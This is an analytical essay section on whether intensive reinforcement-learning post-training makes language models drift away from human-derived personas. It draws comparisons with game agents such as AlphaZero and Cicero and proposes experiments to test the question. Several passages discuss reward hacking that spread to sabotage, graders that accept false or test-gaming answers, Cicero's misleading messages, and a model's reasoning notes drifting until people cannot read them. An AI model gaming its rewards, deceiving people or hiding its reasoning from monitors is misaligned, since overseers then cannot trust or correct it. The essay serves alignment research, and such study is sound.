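#### The doubt about longer training

Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the same work, says that longer and more intensive post-training might make AI systems less persona-like. Marks and colleagues cite training like AlphaZero's as the reason to take this possibility seriously. AlphaZero's networks learned chess, shogi and Go from scratch, without imitating anyone, so their ability to pursue winning effectively cannot come from a human character.

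It is unclear how much language models learn from scratch in post-training. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, and another in which small models seemed to gain new abilities from training on hard chess puzzles. They expect that much more post-training would create more opportunities for goal-directed behaviour that belongs to no persona. They also suggest that personas may be poorly suited to interpreting industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories directly.

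Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not find that their account became a worse guide over that year. They describe this as an intuitive impression. They also work at a company that trains its models to have a particular character, which could keep a persona stable even when other training tends to change it.

### Moves and dispositions in the games

Most game agents offer little evidence about dispositions, because winning was their only measured aim. AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences were changes of technique and don't suggest a change of motive, since the human players it differed from were also trying to win.

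The change in cooperation in Diplomacy is closer to a change in disposition. After self-play, DipNet's successor gave support that effectively helped another country less than half as often as people do. The orders alone don't show whether it was less inclined to cooperate or just less skilled at it. The 2017 negotiation bots became more stubborn after reinforcement learning, which is easier to call a change in disposition, although it affected only how they bargained over books, hats and balls.

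Cicero's planner probably caused some of its misleading messages, so someone who inspected only the text generator would have missed much of the cause. The same problem could arise in products that place a language model inside a larger program that runs its own search or selects among answers.

Nor do similar actions on a task imply similar dispositions, as the two versions of the model in the reward-hacking experiment showed.

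### What the games leave out

#### Rewards that can be wrong

A Go program earns its reward only by winning, so reward-driven drift from human play led to better Go. In a language model, reward-driven drift leads to whatever the grader accepts, which can include false answers and answers that pass a faulty test without solving the problem.

The simulated drivers are a closer parallel to language models than any board game is, because human data taught them rules that their reward left out. Pretraining may teach a language model similar unwritten rules, such as not deleting the user's files to make an error message disappear. If so, weakening the anchor does more harm the more the reward leaves out, and a policy trained with a perfect reward would be a poor guide to how one trained with an ordinary test suite would behave.

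#### Many tasks in one network

Each game agent learned one game, but a language model uses the same weights for proofs, programs and conversation. This sharing could either limit drift or spread it from one task to others.

Training on many tasks at once could limit drift, as it did for the instruction-writing networks of Jacob, Lewis and Andreas. Reinforcement learning on one subject may also have little effect on most others. Beren expects large gains on the rewarded task and little change, or slight harm, elsewhere. The Oxford Martin article similarly predicts deep but narrow skill, and cites DeepMind's agents for Atari video games, which usually got worse at learning one game after training on another.

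But dispositions seem to spread more easily than skills, judging by the sabotage in the reward-hacking experiment. The persona selection model predicts this, because the same Assistant character performs all the tasks. Training on many tasks would then protect a persona only if few of them rewarded behaviour that a bad character is more likely to produce than a good one.

#### Words, and who reads them

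A strange move in Go can work even if nobody understands it, but words work only if someone understands them, so the risk of convention drift depends on who the reader is. Giving words a private meaning usually lowers reward when a person or a fixed program reads the answer, but it may not when two networks learn together, as in the 2017 experiment.

When a reasoning model writes notes to itself, the same network writes each step and later reads it, so training changes the writer and the reader together, as in cooperative self-play. A program that checks only the final answer does not reward the model for keeping those notes intelligible to people. The game cases therefore suggest that a model's written reasoning should drift from human conventions before its answers do.

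Language models start from human language, which makes this drift less likely. As in the coordination game with two allies, a strong shared habit can survive even without a penalty for departing from it, and human language is a very strong habit. It would probably erode first where several wordings serve equally well, or where a shorter notation saves tokens and so earns some reward. Marks and colleagues are unsure what their account predicts. If the model treats its reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts, the text should stay readable, but if it treats the reasoning as a calculation that belongs to nobody, the text may not.

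Readable reasoning is also weaker evidence than it seems that a model has drifted only a little. Go players find new ideas and explain them in ordinary Go terms. A model could likewise change what it bases its answers on and still write normal English.

#### An imitation prior that moves

The game developers trained their systems to imitate records of human play, but new language models learn from an internet that contains a growing amount of text by earlier models, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues point out that each generation may therefore inherit a concept of an AI assistant from the one before. That could keep personas useful, because a new model would have examples of assistants in situations no human has faced.

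It also works like replacing the anchor during training. Each model might stay close to its own imitation prior while that prior moves away from human behavior. Comparing a model only with its own base model would not reveal this drift.

### Observations that would favour each side

To help distinguish the kinds of drift, researchers could train the same base model twice with reinforcement learning, using different random seeds, and then have each resulting model continue the other's half-finished reasoning. If both did as well as they do with their own reasoning, their changes would probably be driven by the reward, as in AlphaZero's chess. If both did worse, they would have developed separate conventions, as the two DORA runs did.

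Researchers could test persona selection with a method similar to AlphaStar's z. They would describe a cautious character and a reckless one in separate prompts, and measure how differently the model acts at several points during reinforcement learning. If the persona account is right, the gap should persist as the model becomes more skilled, except where training has deliberately fixed one character. If the descriptions gradually came to affect only tone on tasks where training had rewarded only success, something other than the described character would be determining the model's actions.

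One study that Marks and colleagues cite found that fewer than 1% of the internal features it examined were specific to the post-trained model. Repeating the measurement on models with ten or a hundred times as much reinforcement learning would show whether the share stays small. A rising share would support the case for large drift, particularly if the new features controlled decisions in many tasks. Current methods may find familiar features more easily than new ones, so a low share would be weaker evidence than a high one.

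The information argument would be weaker if a few thousand rewarded episodes changed a model's honesty across unrelated tasks even when the reward was accurate. Existing results don't settle this, because in the clearest case of misbehaviour spreading to other tasks, the training tasks rewarded cheating. Researchers would need to compare matched training runs with accurate and faulty graders, using the same tests of disposition before and after each run.

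Hoogland's pattern leads to the boldest prediction. Hoogland jokes about waiting a year for an "AlphaProofZero" with a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A strong prover that had never learned from human text or proofs would show that human data is unnecessary in mathematics, as it was in Go. An equally capable general assistant built the same way would be much stronger evidence for the pattern, since it would also have to work with people.
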